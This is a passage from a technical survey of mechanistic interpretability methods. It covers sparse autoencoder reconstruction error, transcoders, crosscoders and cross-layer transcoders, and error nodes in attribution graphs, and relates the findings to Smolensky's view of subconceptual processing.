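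*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that the missing part consists largely of unlearned directions. It trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone, so their features did not have to cover every subject. These SAEs left smaller errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. Training the same kind of dictionary on a narrower subject seems to remove the part of the error that a larger dictionary would.

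An SAE with enough features does not necessarily learn the right ones. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of exactly 3,200 features. When some directions occurred far more often than others, the dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but closely matched only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can evidently reconstruct much of an activation from features that do not correspond to its real components.

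### The encoder's share

An encoder can cause reconstruction error even when the dictionary contains the features needed for an exact reconstruction. In the toy case at the start, the activation was (2, 3) and the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) received scores of 2, 3 and 3.6. If TopK keeps two features, it selects the second and third, and the decoder returns (2.16, 5.88). The first two features would have reconstructed the activation exactly. The encoder scores each feature separately, so the scores don't account for the overlap between the second and third.

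Training could fix this case by changing the encoder's weights, but it can't fix every case at once. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step can't recover every sparse combination correctly, even when exact recovery is possible in principle. The theorem applies when the dictionary has more features than dimensions and at least two features are active at once. The encoder fails because it computes all its scores linearly from the activation, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the activation has dimensions. Setting some scores to zero afterwards doesn't correct the others.

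The theorem doesn't establish how large the resulting error is in practice. Engels and colleagues measured part of it by keeping the decoders of Gemma Scope SAEs and replacing their encoders with gradient pursuit, a search that adds features one at a time to reduce the remaining error. With the same number of active features, this reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

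This result is some evidence against the view that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error, since a better encoder should have reduced any error caused by the encoder's mistakes. The decoder's directions could still be at fault, because they were trained to work with the original encoder. Alternatively, sparsity itself may produce nonlinear error. When only 60 features can be active, whether a direction is included depends on what else is present, so the omissions are not a linear function of the activation. This would explain why the nonlinear part falls when L0 rises and barely changes with a better search.

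A stronger encoder can also improve reconstruction without learning a general method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder in a toy problem. The SAE then recovered the underlying variables almost perfectly on the kinds of input it had seen in training, but it failed completely on a new combination of familiar variables, activating only combinations from its training data.

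### Signals that are always on

A sparse dictionary is poorly suited to a direction that is present on most tokens, because representing it uses one of the few active features almost every time. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active features in their SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small always tracked position, with one more active later in the text and the other more active earlier. They also found pairs of frequent features pointing in nearly opposite directions, and conjectured that optimization had failed and one feature was cancelling the other's false activations.

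Later evidence favors a different explanation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of all such features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer frequent features than the original, whereas removing the directions of equally many rarer features had no such effect. The frequent features therefore reflect something in the network. The opposite pairs also make sense. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

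Some of these features track the position within a sentence or paragraph, the first letter of the next word, or how uncertain the model is about its prediction. We can name these signals, so they are evidence against the form of the dictionary more than evidence for Smolensky's view. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent features, and they suspect that some are mixtures of rarer ones. Since the SAE learned these features, they are only indirect evidence about what it leaves in the error.

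Some opposite pairs in the middle layers come closer to Smolensky's argument, because they seem to stand for different ideas in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and health care from a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one feature of a pair and asked a language model to judge which of the two ideas the resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared the result with examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

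A direction with no fixed meaning resembles Smolensky's coffee pattern, which depended on the container. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pairs represent general properties that are just hard to describe. Even if the meanings change with the text, a conceptual-level account could treat such a direction as a variable that holds the current topic, much as McCoy and colleagues' role-filler scheme binds a word to a position.

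### Curved structure

Days of the week and months of the year form circles in the activations of several language models. The reconstruction error on a circle depends on both the number of features in the dictionary and how many may be active at once. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can exactly reconstruct points spread evenly around a circle if two may be active. If only one may be active, 18% of the variance remains unexplained even with the best choice of strength. Still using one feature per point, a dictionary of eight evenly spaced features leaves 5% unexplained, and one of 24 leaves 0.6%.

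This kind of tiling seems to be common in real SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs often represent a curved structure through scattered features that each respond to one part of it. Shi and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, adding more features kept improving the reconstruction of such structures long after the features outnumbered the dimensions those structures occupy.

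Tiling may also waste capacity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a choice of how many features to assign to each structure in the data. An SAE may then reduce its loss more by dividing a common circle more finely than by learning a rare direction. In one simulation where only the most common structure was curved, a dictionary of 100 million features covered just 3 million structures. It is not yet known whether real SAEs behave this way. When the artificial data also varied in distance from the center, the SAEs stopped tiling early, and the authors think real activations may be similar.

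Curvature could help explain the floor in the error. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces with independently chosen dimension and curvature. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces essentially perfectly. Across most of the other surfaces, dimension largely determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature better predicted the error with the largest dictionary. In the Gemma 2 models, the fitted floor was also higher at layers with more curvature and higher dimension. But the floor could be fitted at only three layers per model, so this ordering could easily be a coincidence.

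Curvature alone doesn't imply a floor, since the error on the circle can be made as small as one likes by using smaller pieces. Unstructured noise would come closer to producing one. Shi and colleagues report that in a control experiment by Gao and colleagues, the error on random Gaussian data fell with dictionary size to the power of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the dictionary would remove about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. It is unknown how much each of these kinds of structure contributes to a real floor.

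### A signal missing from the grammar circuit

All this evidence concerns errors in general. A project at AI Safety Camp, an online research program, studied what the errors do in one task. It used Gemma 2 2B and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model must continue with a plural verb like "go". The project started from a circuit published by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which is a graph of the SAE features and errors that matter most to the choice of verb. Marks and colleagues had found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupts the task, while removing those in attention and MLP outputs does much less damage.

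The project measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained after removing the errors, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every part of the graph replaced by its average. This scale is unreliable when the model has no clear preference, so the researchers kept only the third of the sentences on which it was confident. Removing the errors over a few neighboring layers usually did limited harm. Removing them over layers 11 to 18 did the most, lowering the score to about 0.3.

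The most important errors occur at the last word of the prompt, in the layers before a "plural subject" feature appears at layer 18. The researchers suspected that these errors contained unfinished versions of the feature. They proposed that the network assembles a feature over several layers, and that the intermediate steps don't correspond to any property an SAE at one layer would learn. This hypothesis builds on Anthropic's idea of cross-layer superposition.

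To test this, they replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers, which reduced the score to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their original values. Restoring the plural feature alone did not repair the task, which suggests that the errors do more than help build that feature. Restoring the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 raised the score to about 0.8.

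So most of what the errors contribute reaches the output through features that SAEs capture a few layers later. This counts against the idea that the errors contain something sparse features can't represent, at least in this task. It fits both the hypothesis of unfinished steps and a simpler one, that the earlier SAEs failed to capture some ordinary directions. The researchers found the simpler explanation odd, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to fail to capture something useful for very common grammar. They tried to settle the question with a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by several layers, but could not train a good one.

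A commenter on the study suggested that the later layers may fail without the error only because the reconstruction alone is unlike anything they normally receive. The error would then matter because it returns the activation to its usual range, even if it contained no information about the subject. The researchers replied that inserting the error from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject pushes the model toward the opposite verb, which range correction alone should not do. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, but thought that both effects could be present.

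The commenter also suggested repeating the experiment on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If the linear part produced the effect, the likely source would be directions the dictionary had not learned. The commenter's explanation would fit better if only the nonlinear part produced it. The project had not run this test.

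## Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes a network's activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder approximates that computation for an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. Crosscoders extend SAEs to several layers at once, and cross-layer transcoders do the same for transcoders. Researchers train nearly all of these dictionaries on squared error, so the training target varies but the way errors are weighted doesn't.

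### Predicting an MLP's output

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore transcoders in detail, although others had suggested the idea before. Their transcoder has the same encoder and decoder equations as a ReLU SAE. Only the loss differs, because it compares the transcoder's output TC(x) with the MLP's output instead of with the input x:

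L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

In a transcoder, each feature has an encoder direction, which picks out a pattern in the MLP's input, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the MLP's output. The two directions don't have to be similar, because the MLP can turn one kind of information into another.

For a transcoder, the activation error is MLP(x) − TC(x), and the output gap is the change in the model's predictions when TC(x) replaces MLP(x). The loss is still squared error, which has the same weaknesses as it does for SAEs. Neither measurement is comparable with those for residual-stream SAEs, because a transcoder replaces only what one MLP adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The fair comparison is with an SAE on the same MLP's output.

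### Why the effects become linear

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly for circuit analysis, which traces how earlier features cause later ones. SAE features are hard to use for this because an MLP usually lies between them. Suppose one neuron in the MLP computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and an SAE feature with direction (1, 0) is active at strength 2. If x₂ is 0, the feature raises the neuron's activation by 1. If x₂ is 3, the feature raises it by 2, and if x₂ is −3, the feature has no effect. The feature's influence on anything after the MLP therefore depends on the rest of the text.

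Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a feature after the MLP. An experiment on one text can show this effect, but not whether English surnames would also help activate the later feature, or whether there are texts where the Polish surname feature is active and the later one is not.

A transcoder replaces the MLP, so no neurons lie between its features and those of a later transcoder. If feature i has activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. A feature j in a later layer multiplies the stream by its encoder direction eⱼ to get its score. The direct contribution of i to the score of j is therefore

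zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed once training ends. If dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (1, 0.5), the product is 1, so an activation of 2 adds 2 to the score and an activation of 4 adds 4, whatever else the text contains.

Some nonlinearity remains. The later feature activates only if its score is high enough to pass its ReLU or threshold. Attention controls how much information moves between tokens, and normalization divides the residual stream by its size before each layer. Researchers usually hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run, which makes the effects through attention linear as well.

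The fixed part alone can suggest what a feature responds to, without the need to look at any text. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European and especially Polish surnames.

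Transcoders are a closer test of Smolensky's thesis than SAEs, because his thesis is mainly about processing. He held that the laws relating concept patterns would be exact if the network were linear. Transcoder features affect one another's scores linearly once attention and normalization are fixed, but this holds exactly only for the transcoders. In the original network, the score of feature j also includes eⱼ multiplied by the errors of all the earlier transcoders, and no feature accounts for that part.

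### Comparisons with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B with a range of sparsity penalties. They found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and added cross-entropy loss.

To compare readability, they examined 50 random features from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input, without knowing which dictionary each came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, 1 uninterpretable and 8 doubtful, compared with 38, 4 and 8 for the SAE. Of the interpretable features, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. These samples are large enough to rule out a large loss of readability, but not to establish a gain.

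A plain transcoder has a structural weakness. If k features are active, a small change in the input can change the output only along k decoder directions, unless it switches a feature on or off. A real MLP can respond along many more directions. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose added a direct linear path from input to output:

y = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

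They call this a skip transcoder. At all three dictionary sizes they tested, from 32,768 to 131,072 features, it added less cross-entropy loss than SAEs or plain transcoders, and its features scored better for interpretability. McDougall and colleagues also found that a skip path in their Gemma 3 dictionaries lowers the share of unexplained variance at a given L0.

W_skip makes the gap smaller, but it is a dense matrix that no named feature explains. McDougall and colleagues defend it as the more faithful choice where the MLP's output is partly just a linear transformation of its input, since the features can then represent only what is new. This seems reasonable, but part of the improvement then comes from outside the sparse features. An argument about whether sparse features suffice has to count the skip path's contribution as something they could not do at that sparsity.

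A transcoder's error also depends heavily on the MLP it is trained on. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders with 49,152 features for 32 MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Normalized error was 0.04 to 0.30 for MLPs that process image tokens, but only 0.001 to 0.011 for those that process text tokens. Yet the text transcoders generally had fewer active features (23 to 394, compared with 82 to 605). The dictionaries were of the same type and size, so neither factor explains the difference. Text prompts may vary less than images, or the image MLPs may compute something that is harder to express in a few features.

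### A network whose true features are known

In an ordinary network nobody knows the right features, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary missed them or they don't exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a language model whose MLPs are sparse from the start. The model has five layers and was small enough to train on short children's stories, with 256 numbers per activation. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

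MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

TopK keeps the eight most active neurons for each token, so the output is exactly a sum of eight columns of V_out, the value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The neurons are also fairly readable. When GPT-4o-mini described a neuron and then used the description to predict which texts activate it, its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

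Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the output of the middle layer. Each dictionary had 8,192 features with eight active per token, like the MLP, and both used squared error. The normalized error was 0.01 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE.

To check whether the features were the right ones, they took the cosine similarity between each true value vector and the closest decoder direction, then averaged over all neurons. Random directions would score about 0.24. They repeated the test with other numbers of active features and with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features per token across a batch instead of the number on each token.

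| Dictionary setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active features | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| TopK, 4 active features | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| BatchTopK | 0.701 | 0.411 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE in every configuration, even though it has to learn a nonlinear function while the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues think that an SAE can reconstruct its target from features that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the computation. A transcoder is less able to do this because it has to reproduce the MLP's response to every input.

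The encoder may be another reason. The MLP picks its eight neurons by linear scores on its input, which a transcoder's encoder can copy. An SAE's encoder has to infer the same eight neurons from their sum, and the limit that O'Neill and colleagues proved for one-layer encoders applies to this inference.

Both dictionaries left a gap even though an exact sparse description existed. The transcoder's gap came from the optimization, which did not reach the best solution available. Setting W_enc to V_in and W_dec to V_out would give practically no error, so the dictionary was large enough, had enough active features and had the right form. These weights would also minimize the squared error, so the objective did not favor a different solution. The SAE's gap could come from the optimization, the limits of its encoder, or both.

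This is a counterexample to step 2 of the argument from the gap to Smolensky's thesis, at least if a "good" dictionary means one trained by the usual methods. Even when a network has an exact description in sparse and mostly readable terms, a dictionary of the right size and sparsity can fail to find it.

It is less clear how far the counterexample extends. Transcoders for large models have errors much larger than 1%, and optimization would have to fail much more badly there to explain them. The similarity of 0.709 is more worrying, because it means that a dictionary can explain 99% of the variance with features that often differ substantially from the true ones. Part of this discrepancy may arise because the average similarity counts rare neurons as much as common ones, while squared error depends mostly on the common ones. Shi and colleagues described a similar pattern in artificial data.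 The comparison also covers only the activation error, not how much either dictionary would have changed the model's predictions.

A second experiment in the same study shows how a gap could come from the network itself. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192, and it reached a normalized error of 0.078. About 20 dense neurons carried most of the signal of each sparse neuron, and each dense neuron mixed the signals of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, for what follows "they", for "again" and for expressions of time.

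The sparse MLP also serves as a transcoder for the dense MLP, since it takes the same input and nearly predicts the dense MLP's output, with an error of roughly 8%. The error arises because the dense MLP only approximates the sparse computation, not because the dictionary is flawed. If ordinary MLPs are compressed approximations of a larger sparse computation, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, then a readable description of them would be approximate for the reason Smolensky gave. But another sparse description might fit the dense MLP better, and the study did not include a search for one.

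### What transcoders find in ordinary MLPs

In ordinary models, many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both its encoder and its decoder closely matched those of one neuron in the original MLP. Two thirds of the way through the network, these features made up 58% of all feature activations in Gemma 3 1B and 83% in Gemma 3 27B. They were much rarer in the early layers.

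Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in random seed, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When they enlarged the dictionary from 32,000 to 1 million features, the number of features found under both seeds grew only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately. At each dictionary size, around half or more of the shared features were neuron features. The other features depended much more on the seed, and in the TopK transcoders they also stayed noticeably close to their random starting directions.

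These results fit the Sparse Transformer test, in which the transcoder moved toward the MLP's real units, but they complicate the comparison with Smolensky. He placed individual units at the subconceptual level and concepts in patterns over many units. A transcoder whose most reliable features copy single neurons partly describes the network at the subconceptual level, so a small gap would not be evidence against his view unless those neurons stood for concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but the neuron's weaker activations were harder to interpret.

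Transcoder features can pick out specific phrases, which single neurons rarely do. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, whereas the best-matching neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrase-specific features.

### Properties spread over several layers

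A transcoder for each MLP still treats the layers separately. This is wasteful when the residual stream carries a property forward, because the dictionary at each layer has to learn it again. It can also be misleading when several layers build up a property together, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. Suppose that the MLP in layer 5 writes a property at strength 1 and the MLPs in layers 6 and 7 each add another 0.5. A dictionary at layer 5 has access to only half of the final signal, which may be too small for it to learn a feature. The AI Safety Camp project suspected that something like this caused the errors in its grammar circuit.

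Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for such cases in 2024. It is an SAE trained on activations from several places joined into one long vector. If x_k is the activation at layer k, then

z = σ(Σ W_enc,k x_k + b_enc)

x̂_k = W_dec,k z + b_k

The sum runs over the layers, and the loss adds the squared errors at all of them. Each feature has one activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer. In the example, one feature could write the property at strengths 1, 1.5 and 2, matching the property's growth in the residual stream.

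This basic design lets a feature read a late layer and help reconstruct an early one, although information in the network only flows forwards. For the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues therefore trained "weakly causal" crosscoders on four layers, in which each feature reads one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. To save computation, they started from the features of SAEs trained on single layers and had to remove many that represented the same concept at different depths. In the crosscoder whose training they tracked, the features stayed fairly similar to their starting points. The single-layer features were apparently a good approximation, but training that starts from them may also be slow to find very different features.

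Crosscoders also leave a gap. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder with 16,384 features that covers the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With 81 active features per token, it explained 77% of the variance and recovered 95% of the loss relative to setting the activation to zero, which is a generous baseline. This crosscoder shares features between models rather than between layers, so we can't use it to measure how much of an SAE's error comes from cross-layer superposition.

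### Cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the two ideas. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, as a transcoder's do, and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs to study two of Anthropic's models. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l and y_l is the true output of the MLP there, the CLT computes

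a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l a_k, summed over k from 1 to l

The prediction for one MLP can thus draw on features from every layer up to it. The loss is

L = Σ ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features in all layers. Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's decoder directions, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, each strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, regardless of its exact strength, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

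The penalty also explains much of the appeal of CLTs. If three MLPs contribute to one property, separate transcoders need three active features and incur a penalty of up to 3λ. A CLT can write all three contributions from one feature, with a penalty of at most λ. At the same total L0, it can use the other two active features elsewhere. Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* that this lower penalty also favors CLTs that skip steps the original network performs in its middle layers.

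Ameisen and colleagues report these results for their largest dictionaries:

| Model | Features | Active features per token | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The error for Claude 3.5 Haiku is nearly twice that for the 18-layer model, even though Haiku's CLT has three times as many features and more of them are active. Larger models may need far larger dictionaries, as Gao and colleagues found for SAEs. Enlarging the CLTs reduced the error on both models, at roughly the same L0 on the 18-layer model and at a lower L0 on Haiku. At equal sparsity, CLTs had lower errors than separate transcoders for each layer, and error nodes accounted for less of the influence in their attribution graphs.

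Ameisen and colleagues also replaced every MLP of the 18-layer model with the CLT at once. The replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of prompts. They kept only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain. The figure is still a standard reference, quoted in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

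A normalized error of 11.5% can change half of these predictions because the errors compound. When every MLP is replaced, the CLT no longer reads the clean activations it was trained on. Each error slightly alters the input to the next layer, which can activate the wrong features there and cause further errors. Attention also runs on the altered activations. The 50% therefore measures the combined effect of all the errors and can't be compared with the added loss from inserting one SAE.

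Errors build up the same way in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CLTs usually explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, and the middle layers were the hardest to reproduce. Replacing the later MLPs with CLT reconstructions preserved the model's accuracy at classifying images and sometimes improved it. So did replacing every MLP for only the token that summarizes the image. Replacing every MLP for every token was riskier because errors could compound over more layers.

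They also measured how much of each reconstruction came from each layer. For the tokens that represent image patches, most of the reconstruction came from features in the same layer, so writing across layers helped little. For the summary token, features from many earlier layers contributed. This suggests that the benefit of a CLT over separate transcoders can vary even between tokens in the same network.

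### Transcoders trained on the output

None of the CLTs described above has an output term in its loss. Ameisen and colleagues left it out deliberately, hoping that making the CLT match the model's activations at every layer, "rather than simply its output", would keep the CLT's computation closer to the model's. No one seems to have measured a CLT's gap before and after output training to see how much it shrinks.

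More is known about single-layer transcoders. Braun's and Karvonen's methods apply directly to them, and McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders in this way, among other dictionaries.

The experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. With all four MLPs replaced, their best transcoders trained jointly on KL divergence added about 43% less cross-entropy loss than the best ones trained one layer at a time. This is similar to what Braun and Karvonen found for SAEs. However, the change of objective explains only part of the improvement, because the jointly trained transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors.

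*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports much better agreement on a narrower task. Hu, Ward and colleagues wanted to know what changed in the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when further training turned it into a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept each original MLP and trained a transcoder T to supply only the difference:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

The transcoders had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. Their loss combined the KL divergence, the normalized squared error at every layer, a sparsity penalty and the bridging term described earlier, which makes each transcoder work with the original layers. The next table gives the share of tokens on which the most likely prediction differs from the reasoning model's. The hybrid model has the reasoning model's attention layers and the older model's MLPs.

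| Model | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Older model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without transcoders | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with transcoders, L0 of 0.1 per layer | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with transcoders, L0 of 10 per layer | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fully fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% |

The MLPs in the last row have no sparsity constraint, so they give a practical limit for the method. Their remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in training data. Compared with that limit, sparsity at an L0 of 10 lowers agreement by only 0.7 percentage points. The combined model also stays coherent over thousands of tokens and typically recovers 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training added on benchmarks.

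These figures don't show that output training would bring a full replacement model to 91% agreement, because the original dense MLPs still do most of the computation and the transcoders only have to reproduce what fine-tuning changed. The test text also came from the reasoning model itself and contained many tokens that could be predicted with near certainty, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had filtered such tokens out.

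When Hu and colleagues left the bridging term out of the loss, the squared error at each layer remained low, but the KL divergence rose substantially in models that mixed transcoder layers with original ones. So squared error can miss differences in activations that affect how well later layers work, even when it is measured throughout the network and the loss also includes the final output.

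## Error nodes in attribution graphs

A replacement model often predicts a different token from the original model, as it did on half of the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used to test their 18-layer model. A graph of the replacement model's computation can therefore explain an answer that the original never gave. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoders miss on it. The corrected model matches the original exactly, and the added parts appear in its graph as error nodes.

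### Error terms in feature circuits

The idea comes from earlier work with SAEs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as

x = x̂ + ε(x)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε(x) is the activation error, so the equation is exact by definition. *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of a common fault in SAE features, credits Marks and colleagues with the idea of adding the error back so that inserting an SAE leaves the model's output unchanged.

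The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. Marks and colleagues treated both the errors and the feature activations as steps in the model's computation, and estimated how much each one affects a chosen output. For the prompt "The teacher", the output could be the model's preference for "are" over "is". The effect of a feature or an error is the change in this preference when that feature or error is set to its value on "The teachers". A circuit consists of the nodes (features and errors) with the largest effects.

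Fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's behavior on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. This comparison favors the nodes, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested the circuits without error nodes and found that the task depends heavily on the errors in the residual stream. *RelP* (2025) confirmed this with a different way of estimating effects, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on a part that remains uninterpreted.

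But the errors can't do the task alone either. Deleting a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the errors left in place.

### Building the local replacement model

The local replacement model applies the same idea to transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of whether Qwen-3 models plan words in advance, describe how to build one with a separate transcoder for each layer. The steps are much the same with a CLT:

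1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token, record the MLP's output y, the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factor by which normalization divides the residual stream.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, which predicts an output ŷ.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token, add the constant vector e = y − ŷ to the transcoder's output.

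In the first layer, the transcoder receives the same input as the original MLP, and its prediction plus the error e equals the MLP's true output. The second layer therefore also receives its true input, and the same is true of every later layer. As a result, errors can't compound as they do in an ordinary replacement model, and all activations and output probabilities match the original model's.

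The match holds only for this prompt, because the recorded errors, attention patterns and normalization factors would be wrong on any other text. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it farther away.

### Edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge's weight is the amount one node adds directly to another's score. Freezing attention and normalization makes these amounts linear, so they can be calculated exactly.

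Suppose that feature s has activation a_s and writes along the direction d_s. A later node t reads along the direction u_t, which for a feature is its encoder direction. The edges from a feature and from an error node are

A(feature s → t) = a_s (d_sᵀ J u_t)

A(error node → t) = eᵀ J u_t

The matrix J describes how a vector travels from the first node's layer and token to the second's, summed over all possible routes. A vector that stays in the residual stream arrives unchanged. A vector that passes through an attention head moves to another token and is multiplied by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix specific to that head. Without attention, J is the identity, and the first formula reduces to the one given earlier for transcoders, the product of an activation and two directions.

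A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its edge is the sum of one such term for each layer before t that it writes to. Edges from tokens use the second formula, with the token's embedding vector in place of e. For a logit, Hanna and Ameisen take u_t to be the direction that raises that logit, minus the average of these directions over the vocabulary. The subtraction makes sense because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probabilities.

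A feature's incoming edges sum to its score, apart from any constant terms, which can be counted as error or kept separate. *DifFRACT* gives each transcoder's decoder bias (a constant vector) its own term in the graph. Adding it to the error would be mathematically equivalent, but the error nodes would then include more than what the transcoder failed to capture.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Token nodes also lack incoming edges, but we know what they represent. A feature's score is a weighted sum of the inputs to its encoder, so it is easy to divide among earlier nodes. The error can't be divided this way because it depends on the output of the original MLP, which is nonlinear. The local replacement model therefore stores the error as a constant, and Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". The error does depend on earlier layers in the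 original network, but the graph doesn't show how.

Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1.5). The error node represents the difference, (0.5, −0.5). The squared length of this difference is 0.5, which is 5% of the true output's squared length of 10.

A later feature at the same token reads along (1, −1). The true output adds 3 − 1 = 2 to its input. The transcoder's prediction supplies 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 of this, and the error supplies the other 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Half of the feature's input thus comes from an error with only 5% of the true output's squared length. If the feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5, it is active with the error and inactive without it. Another feature, reading along (1, 1), would get 4 from the prediction and nothing from the error.

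### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. For both, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the matrix Â contains the shares, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

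B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

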